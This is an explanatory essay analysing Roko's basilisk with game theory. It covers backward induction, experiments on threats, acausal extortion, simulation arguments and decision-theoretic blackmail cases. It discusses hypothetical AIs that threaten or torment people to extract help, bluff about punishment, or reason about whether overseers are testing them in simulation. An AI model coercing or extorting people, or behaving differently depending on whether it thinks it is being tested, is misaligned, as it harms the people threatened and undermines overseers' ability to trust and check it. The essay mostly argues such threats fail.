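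In Selten's chain-store paradox, a company faces a potential competitor in each of twenty towns, one after another, and can respond to each entrant with a price war or share the market. In the twentieth town, the company has no later competitors to deter, so it will share the market. Everyone knows this, so a price war in the nineteenth town can't deter the last competitor, and the company will share there too. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town, so all twenty competitors enter, and the company earns 40 instead of the 100 it would get if they all stayed out. The result is paradoxical because it seems obvious that the company should fight the first few entrants to scare off the rest. Selten accepted the logic, but said that in the company's place he would fight the early entrants anyway and expect it to work.

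In 1982, two pairs of economists, David Kreps with Robert Wilson and Paul Milgrom with John Roberts, offered a solution. They supposed that competitors think the company's owner might like price wars. An ordinary company then has a reason to fight early, because sharing the market would reveal that its owner doesn't like them. With Selten's payoffs, a competitor in the last town stays out only if the chance of an owner who likes price wars is above one half. With two towns to go, a chance above one quarter is enough, because an ordinary company will sometimes fight too. Each additional town halves the required chance, so with twenty towns, a chance of one in a million keeps the first competitor out.

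This result should worry anyone who dismisses the basilisk only because a vengeful AI is improbable, since even a tiny doubt about the threatener's motives can make a threat very effective. But the doubt has this effect only because there are many later competitors and each can see what happened to the earlier ones.

The donors, by contrast, all decide how much to give before the AI exists, so none of them can watch it punish somebody and then give more. Carrying out the punishment therefore cannot hasten the AI's arrival.

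The AI might want a reputation for other reasons. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that in practice the effect on other parties can matter as well as the dealings between threatener and victim. An AI with powerful rivals, or one that wanted something from people alive in its own time, might like them to know that it carries out its threats. Tormenting simulated donors in private would not show them this, and doing it in public would be an odd way to show it. The AI never sent those donors a threat, so onlookers would learn more about its cruelty than about whether it keeps its word. Punishing someone who had defied it since it began to run would be better evidence. And if the AI controlled the future alone, as Roko imagined, there would be few people left for a reputation to influence.

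### How people behave

Backward induction assumes that the threatener will do what is best for itself and that the hearer can count on this. Experiments with people do not fully support either assumption.

Beard and Beil (1994), in *Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?*, studied whether players would risk money on another person acting in his own interest. In one version, the first player could take a safe 9.75, leaving 3 for her partner, or let him choose between two outcomes: 10 for her and 5 for him, or 3 for her and 4.75 for him. A self-interested partner would take the 5, so by backward induction she should let him choose. Of 35 first players, 23 took the safe option. The other 12 let their partners choose, and two of those partners gave up 0.25, leaving the first player with 3 instead of 10.

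The cautious players were right to take the safe 9.75. Letting the partner choose pays more on average only if he takes the larger sum more than about 96% of the time, and here the rate was 83%. The players who trusted their partners averaged 8.83. Twelve pairs is a small sample, and across all their treatments Beard and Beil found that nearly everyone chose the larger sum when it was their turn. But it can be sensible not to rely on someone's self-interest when a small departure from it could cost you a lot.

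Some people will also give up money to punish others. In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze first studied in the laboratory, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money. The other can accept the offer or reject it, in which case both get nothing. A self-interested responder would accept even a penny. In practice, the most common proposal is an even split, and proposers who ask for two thirds or more of the money run a serious risk of rejection.

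In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) added threats to a similar game. Their 294 participants played 20 rounds with changing partners. In one version, the first player could take $7 and leave $13, or grab $17 and leave $3. After a grab, the second player could accept the $3 or destroy all the money as punishment. When second players couldn't send messages, they punished 30% of grabs across all versions. In the basic game, they punished 65% of grabs when doing so cost them $1 and 8% when it cost $5.

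In other sessions, the second player could send a message first, and more than half of these messages were threats. In the basic game with messages, the results were:

| Message sent | First player shared | Second player punished a grab |
|---|---|---|
| A threat | 66% | 43% |
| Anything else | 46% | 18% |

So players who made threats were more likely to punish, although they still backed down more often than not. Players who were ready to punish may simply have been more likely to say so, but the link remained when the researchers allowed for differences between individuals. *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019) reports a different result, however, from an earlier and much smaller experiment by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson, in which players had occasion to carry out only five threats and carried out just one.

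Dufwenberg and colleagues explain their results by anger. In their theory, a player is frustrated by the difference between what he expected and the best he can still get, and the more frustrated he is, the more he wants to hurt whoever caused it. Someone who expected $13 and can now get only $3 has a frustration of 10, and may prefer to destroy the money. Someone who expected the grab isn't frustrated and takes the $3. If the second player makes a threat and thinks the first player believes it, he will expect her to share and will be angrier if she grabs, so a threat can become credible because people believe it.

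This does not carry over to Roko's AI, though it resembles the incentive loop in his argument. Even an AI with something like human anger would not have spent years counting on the donors' money, because it would come into existence after they had kept it. It would learn about them as part of history, so in this theory it would have little to be frustrated by.

Anger is not the only motive people have for doing harm. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews experiments on the "joy of destruction", in which people often pay to harm others for no material gain. Small changes in a game can also greatly affect how people behave. *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) collects games that people played only once. Players behaved much as theory predicts in one version of each game, but not in another version with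 different payoffs.

In the small game of blackmail, the hearer should pay if the chance of punishment is above 10%. Human threateners in these laboratory experiments often punished at a higher rate, so a hearer threatened by a person might be wise to hand over the 10.

Backward induction therefore gives the person threatened a reason to think punishment less likely, but it doesn't prove that she can safely refuse. The strength of that reason depends on how well she knows the threatener's motives. She knows that people get angry, hold grudges and sometimes enjoy cruelty. She has much less reason to expect this of a machine, unless somebody designs it that way or it turns out that way by accident.

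### An AI built to punish

The simplest way to make the basilisk credible is to change the payoffs so that the threatener gains 1 from punishing a refusal instead of losing 1. It will then punish a refusal, so the hearer should comply, and the threat becomes what Parfit calls a warning.

A general taste for cruelty would not make the threat work, since an AI that would punish everyone gives nobody a reason to comply. Slantchev applies the test of credibility to promises as well as threats, and the basilisk needs both to be credible. The hearer must believe that the AI will punish her if she refuses and spare her if she complies.

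| The AI's taste | If she refuses | If she pays | Her better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes punishing anyone | Relents | Spares her | Refuse |
| Enjoys punishing only refusers | Punishes | Spares her | Pay |
| Enjoys punishing anyone | Punishes | Punishes | Refuse |

Only the AI in the middle row can extort anything. An AI might become cruel through a design fault, but a fault is much less likely to make it want to hurt exactly those people who heard an argument and failed to act on it. Somebody would probably have to build in that wish on purpose.

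In the popular version, people build the AI because they fear that others will build it and that it will punish them for not helping. Suppose there are a hundred engineers, and at least fifty must work on the AI for it to exist. Each engineer who helps loses 10 units of utility, and if the AI is finished, each one who didn't help loses 100. An engineer does better to help only if she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that at least fifty of the others will. If she thinks none of the others will help, she shouldn't either, and all hundred would prefer that nobody helped.

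One commenter who answered the worried LessWrong reader pointed out that the bad outcome requires the engineers to settle on building an extortionate AI, out of all the AIs they could build. The commenter agreed that people would have a hard time organising a general refusal if extortionate AIs were the only kind on offer. But first everyone would have to agree to build only that kind, which is harder to organise, and nobody wants it. An engineer who is afraid of the basilisk can work on an AI that protects people from it.

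A single builder with enough resources would not need to coordinate with anyone. He could announce that he was building a vindictive AI and demand money from everyone who heard. He would be like Schelling's extortionist, except that an AI would carry out the threat. But this would be an ordinary threat from a living person, and people could ask for evidence, call the police or destroy the machine.

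The builder would also have a credibility problem. If nobody paid, finishing the AI would cost him a great deal and bring him nothing, and he would have to live alongside a machine designed to torment people. By backward induction, he would abandon it. Making the AI value punishment for its own sake therefore makes the threat credible only if the builder has bound himself to finish it or actually wants the cruelty.

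### Who punishes the punisher?

In the online discussion *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, the original poster suggests that an AI might suspect that it is in a simulation and that whoever runs it will punish the AI for being merciful. The AI would then have an ordinary, causal reason to torture the donors: to protect itself.

A commenter replied that the same question arises about whoever runs the simulation. If that agent punishes mercy because it fears someone else, there must be a further punisher, and so on. The commenter thought this could continue until the heat death of the universe but would then stop, so the fear would be unfounded.

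The chain-store argument applies again if the number of punishers is known. Suppose a third AI watches the second, which watches the first, which is deciding what to do about the donors. Nobody will punish the third for relenting, and punishing would leave it worse off, so it relents. The second can therefore relent without being punished, and does, and the first relents for the same reason.

But the argument works only if each AI knows its level. Suppose there are ten levels, and an AI thinks it equally likely to be on any of them. If it expects every AI above it to punish mercy, it has a 90% chance of being punished for mercy. If that punishment would be a loss of 100, it will accept a loss of 1 to punish the donors and avoid the risk, even if it is in fact at the top. If it expects the others to be merciful, it will be merciful too and avoid the loss of 1. Both patterns are stable, much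 as they were for the hearers and the threatener, and having a top level does not determine which one occurs. The worried LessWrong reader imagined an infinite hierarchy of enforcers, which has no top level from which the induction could start.

So the fear is coherent, but it is justified only if there is a reason to expect severity rather than mercy from those higher in the hierarchy. Everyone there would save resources if they all relented. The AI also has to consider simulations with the opposite rule. Another commenter passed on Rolf Nelson's proposal that people commit to creating many simulations of such an AI and punishing it there if it tortures anyone. The original poster disliked this because it means creating minds in order to threaten them, much as the basilisk does.

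Nobody has to go that far to make an AI wary of cruelty. If both kinds of test seem equally likely and the penalties are the same, mercy is the better choice because the AI loses nothing by it. But the tests are probably not equally likely, because people who are about to give a machine great power have an obvious reason to check first, in a simulation, whether it would torture anyone. It is hard to see why they would want to punish it for refusing.

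## Can a threat from the future work without causing anything in the past?

Backward induction is less reassuring to donors if the AI follows a logical decision theory, because such an AI may treat their earlier predictions of its behaviour as depending on what it decides now.

A threat from the future can work without causing anything in the past, because people act on their predictions. A tenant who knows that her landlord raises the rent every January starts saving in the autumn. Her prediction of the increase causes her to save, not the increase itself, which hasn't happened yet. Roko's AI has to reason in a much stranger way, like a landlord who raises the rent in January so that his tenant will have saved the previous autumn.

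### How the two decisions are linked

In an acausal threat, the hearer and the AI each reason about the other:

1. The hearer works out what the AI would do to people who refuse.
2. She complies if she concludes that it would punish them, and refuses if she concludes that it wouldn't.
3. Once the AI exists, it works out that she reasoned like this, and that her conclusion was right because she followed the same steps it is now following.
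4. It therefore treats its decision and her prediction as two runs of one calculation, which must give the same answer.
5. If the answer is "punish", she complied, and if the answer is "relent", she refused. The AI would rather she had complied, so it decides to punish people who refuse.

As in the earlier model with many hearers, this works only if the hearer can tell a real punisher from a bluffer. The AI's choice must also depend on whether she can tell.

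In the Alice and Bob example, Bob gains 50 if Alice leaves him the money and loses 1 if he punishes her. Suppose she can no longer read his code perfectly. She leaves the money with probability *r* if he really would punish her, and with probability *s* if he wouldn't. Bob then averages 50*r* − (1 − *r*) if he would punish her and 50*s* if he is bluffing.

| How well Alice can tell | Pays a punisher | Pays a bluffer | Bob's average if he punishes | Bob's average if he bluffs |
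|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 100% | 0% | 50 | 0 |
| Very slightly | 32% | 30% | 15.32 | 15 |
| Not at all | 30% | 30% | 14.3 | 15 |

If Alice can't tell at all, Bob does better to bluff.

The AI must also care about predictions that people made before it existed, and one commenter who answered the worried LessWrong reader doubted that it would. Suppose an AI starts out following causal decision theory and will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow. If the predictor is going to examine it tonight, the AI should rewrite itself now to take one box, because this will cause the predictor to fill the box. But if the predictor examined it yesterday, rewriting itself would gain it nothing. Such an AI would therefore care about predictions made after it rewrites itself but not about earlier ones, and the donors' predictions are all earlier.

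The reader replied that an AI might learn timeless decision theory before it became superintelligent, and then have no reason to give it up. The commenter answered that learning about a theory doesn't mean adopting it. An AI could follow a logical decision theory from the start only if its builders or training made it do so.

### Why the AI would rather bluff

Yudkowsky gave his fullest reply to Roko on Reddit in 2014. Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong moderator, reproduces it in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023).

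Yudkowsky starts with the obvious objection that punishment can't cause a better past, but he doesn't rely on it because it assumes causal decision theory. He says that most challenges to the view that rational players always defect in a prisoner's dilemma also challenge this quick dismissal of the basilisk.

His next objection applies even if the AI follows a logical decision theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player does best if she convinces her partner that she will cooperate if and only if he does, and then defects after he cooperates. He can rule this out only if he knows a great deal about how she makes decisions. Similarly, an AI that could influence people in this way would do best to let them fear the punishment and then not use any resources to carry it out. To give it a reason to follow through, a hearer would have to know enough about it to rule out a bluff. Yudkowsky thinks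 that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" has that knowledge, and that nobody could get themselves blackmailed even by trying.

Yudkowsky allows that two AIs might manage it if they knew each other well enough and badly wanted to cooperate. But they would make the effort because both would gain, whereas a hearer who did the same work would only give a blackmailer a reason to hurt her. He adds that there are other obstacles, which he won't describe in case this one fails. Nobody else can check those, so they add little to his case.

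The worried reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had once suggested it could be rational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a machine in another universe that wants only paperclips. If people can trade with such a machine without knowing it in detail, why can't it threaten them? But on a logical decision theory, cooperating makes sense only if the machine's choice is linked to yours, and the example doesn't show that a human could establish such a link.

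Arnold, like Yudkowsky, argues that making a specific, conditional deal with a future AI requires simulating it in great detail, which a human who vaguely imagines one isn't doing. To illustrate this, he takes literally the internet joke of calling an absurdly overcomplicated idea "galaxy-brained" and imagines a mind that runs on the energy of 100 billion stars. He would want at least a planet-sized brain before trying such a deal himself, and he thinks that by then he would probably also know how to trade with minds that don't extort anyone.

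### How small a difference would be enough?

A commenter on Arnold's post asked why the hearer needs such strong knowledge, since the AI might find torture worthwhile even if it made people only slightly more likely to help.

Bob should punish if 50(*r* − *s*) is more than 1 − *r*, and in the table a gap of two percentage points between *r* and *s* is enough. If the gift were worth 50 billion to him instead of 50, a gap of about 1 in 70 billion would be enough. The stakes for Roko's AI might well be that high, because so many lives depend on how soon it arrives.

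Another commenter recalled an earlier argument in which someone asked whether a superintelligence could get the relevant probability below "something crazy like 1/10^24". Nate Soares, who wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Yudkowsky, reportedly answered, "Flatly: yes." The commenter explained that the AI would know the person could not tell whether it would follow through.

Nobody has measured this probability, but Soares is clearly right in at least one case. Suppose a woman gives money because a frightening story kept her awake, and she never works out what the AI would decide. She would have given just as much if the AI had been going to relent, so the gap between *r* and *s* is exactly zero. Multiplying that gap by the stakes also gives zero, however large the stakes are.

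Compliance and punishment might often occur together because societies that build cruel AIs also tend to contain fearful people. But as with the imaginary smoking lesion, this ordinary correlation alone would give a logical AI no reason to punish anyone.

The case is harder if the hearer tries to follow the AI's reasoning and gets some of it right. Her prediction might then depend slightly on the AI's decision, and it is difficult to see how anyone could show that the dependence is below 1 in 10^24.

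### Sharing only part of the AI's reasoning

The best reply to Yudkowsky is in the April 2026 LessWrong post that treats the basilisk as a real danger. The post argues that a hearer doesn't need to model a superintelligence in detail, because nearly all of its mind has no bearing on whether it tortures people from its past. The relevant part is a short argument about incentives, which humans can follow.

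We often predict people this way. You can be confident that a stranger will step out of the path of a bus even if you know nothing about his childhood or politics. Two calculators can agree on a sum even if their circuits are different. So Arnold's requirement of a planet-sized brain may be too strong.

The author also considers how the AI might bluff by running the human version of the argument in a sealed-off part of its mind, reaching the conclusion "punish", and then ignoring it. The author replies that under a logical decision theory, the same reasoning determines what the human should expect and what the AI should do. If the AI can rationally discard the conclusion, the human was wrong to think the argument sound.

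This is true, but it doesn't answer the bluffing objection. It shows that a frightened hearer would have made a mistake, not that the AI would punish her. The short form of the argument is that people who expect punishment will help, so the AI should be one that punishes. A bluffing AI would agree that such people will help, but would add that they can't tell whether it will really punish anyone, so it doesn't need to. This extra step is as simple as the others, so a hearer who shares the simple part of the AI's reasoning can follow it too, and should then expect the AI not to punish her.

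Admittedly, a twin can't bluff her own twin, because whatever one plans, the other plans too. If a hearer were related to the AI in that way, the AI couldn't secretly decide to relent. But the hearer would need a reason to think that the simple argument settles the AI's decision and that nothing else in its mind overrules it, and for that she would have to know something about the rest of its mind. Similarly, you would be wrong about the man and the bus if he were a stuntman.

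People who follow the same steps of the argument also disagree about whether the AI would punish refusers or relent. When two of them disagree, at most one has reproduced the AI's calculation, and neither can tell which. If their disagreement comes from temperament, it would give an AI no reason to punish anyone.

The author also suggests that the AI could use fewer resources by carrying out the threat in only a small, random share of the possible worlds in which it exists. But if hearers wouldn't notice the difference between an AI that punishes people in every world and one that does so in one world in a million, they wouldn't notice if it never punished anyone, and the AI could save the remaining resources too.

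### Could the hearer already be in a simulation?

Another version of the threat doesn't depend on the hearer making accurate predictions. The original poster in *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* suggests that people who think about the basilisk may already be simulations that somebody created to punish those who refuse. A refuser's punishment would then lie in her own future, so even causal decision theory would require her to take it into account.

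The poster imagines asking, in effect, "Should I do all I can to create someone who will ask this same question and suffer horribly if they answer no?" Someone who asks this could be in either of two worlds. In the ordinary one, about seven billion people exist and perhaps one in ten thousand has ever asked the question. In the simulated one, people who answered yes have filled the universe with simulated people who are asking it.

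The poster then relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, which is that you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all observers. The probability that a random observer is asking the question is 0.0001 in the ordinary world and about 1 in the simulated one. Finding yourself asking it therefore favours the simulated world by a factor of 10,000.

That sounds overwhelming, but a likelihood ratio only multiplies the odds you started with:

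| Chance of the simulated world beforehand | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 50% |
| 1 in a million | About 1% |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | About 1 in 100 million |

She would need to start with a chance of more than about 1 in 190,000 to reach the 5% at which a hearer in the earlier model should comply. She has already counted the thought itself, so this starting chance has to come from other evidence that people will answer yes, gain control of most of the universe's resources and spend them on this, and she has very little such evidence.

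The same method would support almost any strange scenario. Suppose a man wonders whether a goldfish is bored with its plastic castle, and only one person in a billion is wondering this. Under this method, his thought would be evidence, by a factor of a billion, for a universe full of simulated people wondering the same thing. That is 100,000 times stronger than the evidence for the basilisk's simulations.

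His mistake is to choose the hypothesis to fit the thought after he has had it. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common thoughts and he has no reason to expect a universe full of one rather than another. He must then divide the chance that the universe is full of some single thought by 10,000 to get the chance that it is full of this one. He is 10,000 times more likely to have this thought in a universe full of it than in an ordinary one, but that only cancels the division. He should be no more confident that he is in a universe full of a single thought than he was before he thought about the goldfish.

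The poster admits that the argument would support any hypothesis on which most observers share our exact thoughts, and that it may lead to solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. The poster replies that the basilisk at least explains why the universe would be full of this particular thought, and it does have that advantage over the goldfish. But a different simulator might fill the universe with people asking the same question and punish those who answer yes, perhaps to discourage extortion. Having the thought favours this simulator by the same factor of 10,000, so the hearer can't use it to work out which answer is safer.

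Later in the discussion, the poster doubted whether the self-sampling assumption should be used. The poster had found an alternative view in a post by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which exactly one observer in either world is *me*. On that view, the chance that I would be having this thought is no greater in the simulated world, so the factor of 10,000 disappears. The poster didn't know which view was right.

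### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The case for worrying that you are a copy is much stronger if you already know that the copies exist. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Adam Elga imagines that Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends misleading messages, writes to tell him that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading the same message, and will be tortured unless he surrenders.

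Elga thinks that Dr. Evil should now give himself an even chance of being the duplicate, and should therefore surrender. His argument uses a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers make a duplicate of him and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Both men then wake up with the same memories. Elga argues in three steps:

1. If Al learned that he was the original, he should still give heads a 10% chance, because the researchers duplicate him however the coin lands.
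2. If he learned only that "either the coin landed heads and I am Al, or it landed tails and I am the duplicate", he should again give heads a 10% chance.
3. Both can be right only if "tails and I am Al" is exactly as likely as "tails and I am the duplicate". The same then holds for heads.

Step 2 is the controversial one. Elga defends it with a variation in which only Al wakes up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes up if it lands tails. Al went to sleep 90% sure that it would land tails. Whoever wakes up remembers being Al, so if he trusted that memory completely, he would be sure that the coin had landed heads, even if it had landed tails. Elga concludes that the man who wakes has learned nothing about the coin. A critic can reply that this already assumes waking with Al's memories is no evidence of being Al. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Brian Weatherson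 objects that principles like Elga's usually confuse risk, where we know the chances, with uncertainty, where we don't.

Even if Elga is right, his principle doesn't support the basilisk argument. It requires equal confidence only between indistinguishable situations within the *same* possible world. He calls it absurd to extend this to different worlds, since we would then have to think it as likely as not that we were brains in vats. He thinks we can reasonably give such ordinary sceptical hypotheses very little credence, even if our evidence doesn't rule them out. Unlike Dr. Evil, who knows that his world contains a duplicate of him, someone who hears Roko's argument doesn't know that her world contains any simulations of her. The claim that it does is an ordinary sceptical hypothesis.

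The bluffing problem also applies here. A copy's donation builds nothing in the real world, so the AI benefits from the copies only if they influence the original. The Philosophy Defense Force can influence Dr. Evil because it can write to him and he knows it tells the truth, but a future AI can't write to anyone in its past. If the original fears that copies of her exist, she will be just as afraid whether or not the AI ever runs them.

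Elga is uneasy about his own conclusion, because Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats that shared his experiences and would suffer if they surrendered. He should then think he is probably one of those brains, and refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. Similarly, an AI that wanted people to resist the basilisk could outnumber its simulations with others that reward refusal.

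### Would other minds forbid extortion?

Andrew Critch, who used Payor's lemma to show how a group can reach agreement by reasoning about itself, thinks that stories about one human and one blackmailer give a misleading picture. If distant civilisations can influence each other by reasoning at all, there are probably many of them. In the passage that *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes, he makes three points against the usual story:

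- Simulating one another is a wasteful way to reach agreement, since a short proof or argument can do the same job.
- Dealing with one partner at a time is also wasteful. A civilisation does better to produce something that many others value, because all of them may then reward it.
- Civilisations can agree on norms as well as trades, and can refuse to deal with those who break them.

Critch expects these norms to resemble ordinary morality, especially respect for boundaries such as a person's skin or the fence around a family's yard. For example, he says aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth. Extortion overrides consent, so an AI that practised it might lose far more from others' disapproval than it gained from a few frightened donors.

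But Critch strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and follow such norms, and he points out that humans often treat each other badly too. A commenter added that if civilisations tend to lose control of their AIs, most of the participants might be machines that nobody intended to build. It would then be hard to predict what they would agree on.

The April 2026 post raises a different worry, that the norms might not cover us. Superintelligences might protect only minds that can take part fluently in this kind of reasoning. Humans similarly keep animals out of our own bargains because they can't argue with us. Arnold suggests that in such a society we would be like a child in a room full of adults, only some of whom are friendly.

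This worry has some force, but it is hard to reconcile with fear of the basilisk. A farmer can mistreat a cow, but he can't blackmail her, because she can't understand the threat. If humans reason too poorly about superintelligences to share in their norms, we probably also reason too poorly for their acausal threats to reach us. There might be a level in between, since a child can understand a bully's threat years before she can sign a contract. But the child can see the bully, and she has probably seen what he does to people who refuse. To be in her position, we would have to predict superintelligences well enough to tell which ones would carry out their threats, yet not well enough for them to count us as parties to their agreements. The post gives no reason to think that we are at this level.

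### When both sides are advanced AIs

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, agrees with Yudkowsky that acausal extortion of humans by AIs probably doesn't work. In a comment on Arnold's post, he says he is "pretty worried" about what happens after people develop advanced AI, whether or not it shares human values, because the argument that humans are safe will then no longer apply.

Yudkowsky's objection may not apply between AIs. Humans are safe because they can't tell a real punisher from a bluffer, but two AIs that could inspect or prove things about each other's programs might be able to. An AI that could verify a threat would give the threatener a reason to carry it out. Sharing human values wouldn't protect such an AI, and might expose it to threats that wouldn't work on other machines. For example, a rival could threaten to torture simulated people, which would matter to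 an AI that cared about people but not to one that cared only about paperclips.

Dai thinks that fully understanding the problem requires answering philosophical questions that humans probably won't resolve soon without help from a superintelligence. This is one reason he wants to preserve and improve our civilisation's ability to do philosophy, so that it can make the right decisions when such dealings become possible. His worry gives nobody a reason to send money to a basilisk today, because humans can't verify its threat. But an AI that can verify a threat isn't protected by ignorance in this way, and would need another reason to refuse.

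## Is it rational to ignore threats as a policy?

Someone who can verify a threat might still protect herself by having a policy of never giving in, provided the threatener knows about it. A threatener who would lose something by carrying out a threat has no reason to make one he expects to fail. But he may make it anyway, by mistake or out of stubbornness, and then she will suffer for her policy. Philosophers disagree about whether she should stick to it at that point.

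### Parfit's island

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines people who are "transparent", meaning that everyone can see what everyone else is disposed to do. A threat-fulfiller always carries out his threats, even when doing so is worse for him. In everything else he acts in his own interest, so he makes a threat only if he expects it to work.

In the case Parfit calls "My Slavery", two transparent people share a desert island. One of them becomes a threat-fulfiller and forces the other to work for him by regularly threatening to blow up the island. The slave can't escape by killing his master, because the bomb will go off unless the master keeps dialling a secret number. The only limit on the master's power is that he must leave the slave a life worth living, or the slave will have nothing to lose by refusing.

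The slave frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who always ignores threats, even when he knows this will be worse for him. The master sees the change and stops threatening him, since the slave would ignore the threat and the master would have to carry it out and die. Parfit assumes that the slave can change in this way only by coming to believe that it is always rational to ignore threats. So the slave makes himself believe it, which is sensible because he takes a small risk and almost certainly gains his freedom.

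In the sequel, "How I End My Slavery", both men are unlucky. The master forgets for a moment that his former slave now ignores threats, and threatens to blow them both up unless the former slave gives him a coconut he has just picked. The former slave knows that the master will do it but keeps the coconut, and they both die.

Parfit concludes that it was rational for the man to become a threat-ignorer but irrational for him to keep the coconut, which was disastrous for him and better for no one. Parfit is willing to call him "rationally irrational", because he acted on a belief that he had good reason to acquire. But a useful belief can still be false, just as the Earth would still be round if people benefited from believing it was flat.

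### Can an act inherit the rationality of a plan?

David Gauthier, who thought that a rational person could drink Kavka's toxin, rejects this way of judging each act separately. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) adapts an example from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's a week later. Both men will do better if they harvest together. The neighbour will help only if he expects help in return, and he is good at spotting insincerity. But once the farmer's own crops are in, he will gain nothing by returning the favour, since he is about to sell up and retire to Florida and won't need a good reputation. If he always does what is best for him from that moment on, he won't help. His neighbour can work this out, so they both harvest alone.

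Gauthier thinks the farmer should choose between whole courses of action. The farmer can't choose to give a sincere assurance and then break it, because giving it sincerely includes intending to keep it. The best course open to him is to give the assurance and keep it. Helping his neighbour is then rational because it belongs to that course, even though leaving for Florida would suit him better at the time.

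Gauthier defends drinking the toxin in the same way, and thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". For a million dollars, most people would agree to spend a night strapped to a couch, with a time lock set to pour the toxin into their mouths in the morning, if nothing else would convince the billionaire. Simply making up one's mind to drink it would be easier than using the straps.

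Gauthier at first accepted that the threat-ignorer was right to keep the coconut, but he later changed his view. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that none of the possible revisions succeeds. Gauthier proposed that we should act on a disposition only while we still have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better. This seems to allow the threat-ignorer to hand over the coconut, because he learns from the fatal threat that his disposition was a mistake. But suppose the disposition had already saved his life once, and a rescue party has just landed, so he will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. Acquiring the disposition did make his life go better, so on Gauthier's proposal he should still let the master kill him.

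Gauthier could say instead that a disposition must be useful at the time of acting. That gives the right answer on the beach, but Parfit points out that it would no longer support the farmer's helping his neighbour, since being trustworthy benefits the farmer while he is negotiating and not when he has to do the work. This requirement also justifies strange behaviour. In another of Parfit's examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are now pointless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. His madness protects him, but it is hard to believe that this makes burning the manuscripts rational. Parfit calls such acts unwelcome side effects of a good policy, which needs only the disposition to work.

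Gauthier's theory also supports promises better than it supports defiance. He holds that a rational person can't commit himself to an act if he believes performing it would leave him worse off than if he had made no commitment. The farmer passes this test, because getting help and returning it is better than harvesting alone. The threat-ignorer seems to fail it, because if he ever has to act on his commitment he will die, whereas without it he would have remained a slave with a life worth living.

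### Mechanical and retro blackmail

Functional decision theory offers a different defence of refusing. An agent who follows it asks which decision would be best, given that the threatener has already predicted it, rather than whether she once had good reason to acquire a disposition.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a case they call "mechanical blackmail". A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only the victim can stop it, by wiring the blackmailer $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. She predicts perfectly. The victim then learns by letter that the program is running.

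A victim who follows causal decision theory pays, because losing $1,000 is much better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this, which is why she chose her. A victim who follows FDT reasons in three steps:

1. If people who decide as I do pay when they get such a letter, the blackmailer predicts it and sends one, and I lose $1,000.
2. If we refuse, she predicts that too and never starts the program, and I lose nothing.
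3. Refusing is therefore better, and I refuse.

She reasons this way even with the letter in her hand. Since the blackmailer never makes mistakes, someone who would refuse receives a letter only in the blackmailer's imagination.

A causal decision theorist who foresaw the threat could protect herself by committing not to pay. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) show in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* why this is not always enough. In their "retro blackmail" case, a researcher has a copy of the original program of a wealthy AI that trades on the stock market. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays him $100 million, but he will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. After he gets the copy but before he decides whether to release the virus, the AI can rewrite itself so that it will never pay.

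If the AI follows CDT, it turns down the chance to rewrite itself. The researcher is studying the old copy, so nothing the AI does now can change what he finds. If he is going to release the virus, the AI would rather be free to pay him. If it is sure that the copy would pay, it will even give up $49 million to avoid the rewrite, since refusing to pay the researcher would cost it an extra $50 million. If the AI follows a logical decision theory, it expects the copy to face the same choice and reach the same conclusion for the same reasons. It therefore rewrites itself, and the researcher leaves it alone because he can see from the copy that it would do so.

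Soares and Fallenstein conclude that choosing a whole policy in advance isn't enough, because an agent who counts only the causal effects of her policies still pays the retro-blackmailer. She must also treat her decision as settling what the copy does, but they admit that nobody has a fully satisfactory account of how to do this. She has to imagine a fixed program giving an answer that it doesn't give, which is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is 3159.

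### Blackmailers who make mistakes

Real blackmailers sometimes mistakenly threaten people who would refuse to pay. An agent who follows FDT allows for this by comparing what payers and refusers lose on average. Suppose the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay, and threatens a refuser by mistake 0.09% of the time. Payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $900 on average, so the agent refuses. If the error rate rose to 0.11%, refusers would lose $1,100 on average, and the agent would pay.

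If the blackmailer threatens only half of those who would pay, paying costs $500 on average. Refusing is then better only if she threatens fewer than one in 2,000 refusers, because a one-in-2,000 chance of losing $1,000,000 also costs $500 on average.

| Share of payers threatened | Share of refusers threatened | Payer's average loss | Refuser's average loss | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
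| All | 9 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $900 | Refuse |
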